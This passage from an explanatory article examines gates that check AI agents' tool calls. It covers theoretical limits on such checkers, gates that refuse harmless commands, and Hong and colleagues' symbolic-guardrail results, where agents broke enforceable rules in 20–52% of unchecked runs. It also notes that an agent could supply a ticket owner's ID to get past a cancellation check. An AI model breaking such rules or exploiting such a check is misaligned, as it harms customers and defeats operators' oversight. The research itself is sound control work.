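None of this contradicts the theorems, which cover checkers that have to work for every program or every agent. Many individual programs are easy to check, and Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle seldom arises except in programs built to cause it. The theorems apply again if a permitted tool runs arbitrary code and the gate tries to decide whether each program is harmful. Limits on memory and running time make that question decidable, but Franco and Gershenson prove that it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the program's whole time limit, so checking a program that may run for an hour could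 take about an hour.

### The safe actions a gate refuses

A gate that never allows a forbidden action also blocks some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that this is unavoidable for a gate that approves or rejects programs. Suppose the gate's rulebook certifies only safe programs. Someone writes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes the customer database if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would delete the database, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So no certificate exists, and the program never deletes anything. The program is therefore safe, but the gate can't certify it.

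This program needs to contain only the rulebook and a little extra code, so a rulebook of n bits misses a safe program of about n bits. A longer rulebook misses a different one. No shop needs to run such a program, but the same limitation affects ordinary work. A gate that can't determine the effects of shell commands has to refuse even a harmless command that counts the lines in a report. LEANGUARD lost many ordinary tasks, which shows how much work refusals can block, though most of that loss came from missing permissions.

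Pérez-Acle's remedy is to give the gatekeeper a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, instead of requiring a verdict on every program. What it must allow and what it must refuse correspond to the floors and ceilings in the work of Vatsa and colleagues. The gatekeeper may refuse anything that neither covers. For the shop, a floor requires it to allow a confirmed refund within the limit, and a ceiling forbids an unconfirmed write. Neither covers an unusual but harmless shell command, so the shop can refuse it without breaking a guarantee.

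Duties are harder to check and enforce than prohibitions. Pérez-Acle proves that for the requirement "every customer eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm compliance or violation, since a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow. A deadline removes this difficulty, because after 24 hours the shop can check the record to see whether an answer went out. But a gate that only blocks calls can't make the agent write one. The shop needs a separate program that tracks the deadline and passes the customer to a person, and Bice's stranded passenger would need the same kind of program.

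### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues studied symbolic guardrails, their term for checks that ordinary code performs without a language model. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agents' safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy and another 19 gave it only broad goals, such as maintaining the highest level of discretion. Only five had concrete rules, all for agents with a narrow job, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had any.

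It was sometimes impossible to turn the other benchmarks into rules. In one, an employee asks whether a potential customer counts as qualified, "considering the recent discussions", and the agent is supposed to refuse because of privacy. In another task from the same benchmark, the question begins "after assessing recent discussions" and the agent is supposed to answer it, so no sensible rule fits both tasks.

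In the three policies the researchers analysed, code could in principle enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, and only five of those needed a record of earlier calls or of where information had come from. But an enforceable requirement may still need knowledge that the developers lack. The medical policy had 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the researchers wrote checks for 23. The other ten depended on medical facts that an expert would have had to list, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

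They then ran the agents with and without these checks:

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant, but those for the airline could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because an agent that learns which rule it broke can try something else. The gains are encouraging given that other gates caused losses, but much stronger models than GPT-5 now exist and may need less help.

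With the checks in place, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this result was guaranteed because the same code blocked violations and counted them. The count excluded the remaining 33 requirements. Some checks also rely on information from the agent. For instance, the airline's cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies as an extra argument. An agent that has found the owner's ID could supply it when a stranger asks to cancel the ticket, so a real airline should take the ID from the login.

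Several of the requirements that code can't enforce have partial remedies. A language model can check for invented information or an unsuitable tone, but may miss some cases. A fixed template for the message after a cancellation avoids the problem, because the model doesn't write the text. If the agent must collect the customer's details before discussing the trip, the airline can have a separate agent with no access to the booking tools collect them.
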